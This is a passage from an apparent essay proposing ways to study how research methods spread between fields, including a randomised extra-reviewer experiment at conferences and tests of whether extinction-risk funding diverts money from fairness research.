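The examples of rediscovery are a biased sample, because people noticed them for being striking. A better study would draw a random sample of methods from each field and record when another field first needed each one, first used it and first cited its source. It could then compare these delays with how long methods take to spread within a field. If methods took two years to reach another conference in the same field and three to reach a different field, separation could explain about a year of the delay. Deciding when a field first needed a method would be the hardest part, so the researchers should do that before they look up who used it.

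A conference could test the effect of contact between communities by giving a random half of its submissions an extra reviewer from another community. For instance, an alignment paper on coding agents might go to somebody who works on program repair. The organisers could record how often the extra reviewers pointed out relevant earlier work, and whether the authors changed an experiment or only added a citation. Changed experiments would be much better evidence than added citations that contact speeds up research.

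Testing Zollman's argument would require a different measurement. Contact would also have a drawback if outside reviewers made the submissions more alike and researchers dropped approaches that later turned out to work. The organisers would have to follow the papers for several years to find out whether this happened.

Researchers could test the distraction argument with the records of donors and governments that have paid for both kinds of work. They could check whether a donor's grants for fairness research fell when it began to fund work on extinction risk, and compare the change with that among donors that never did. They could also count regulators' staff and investigations before and after a change of remit. Unlike a survey of newspaper readers, these records would show whether one kind of work took money or staff from the other.
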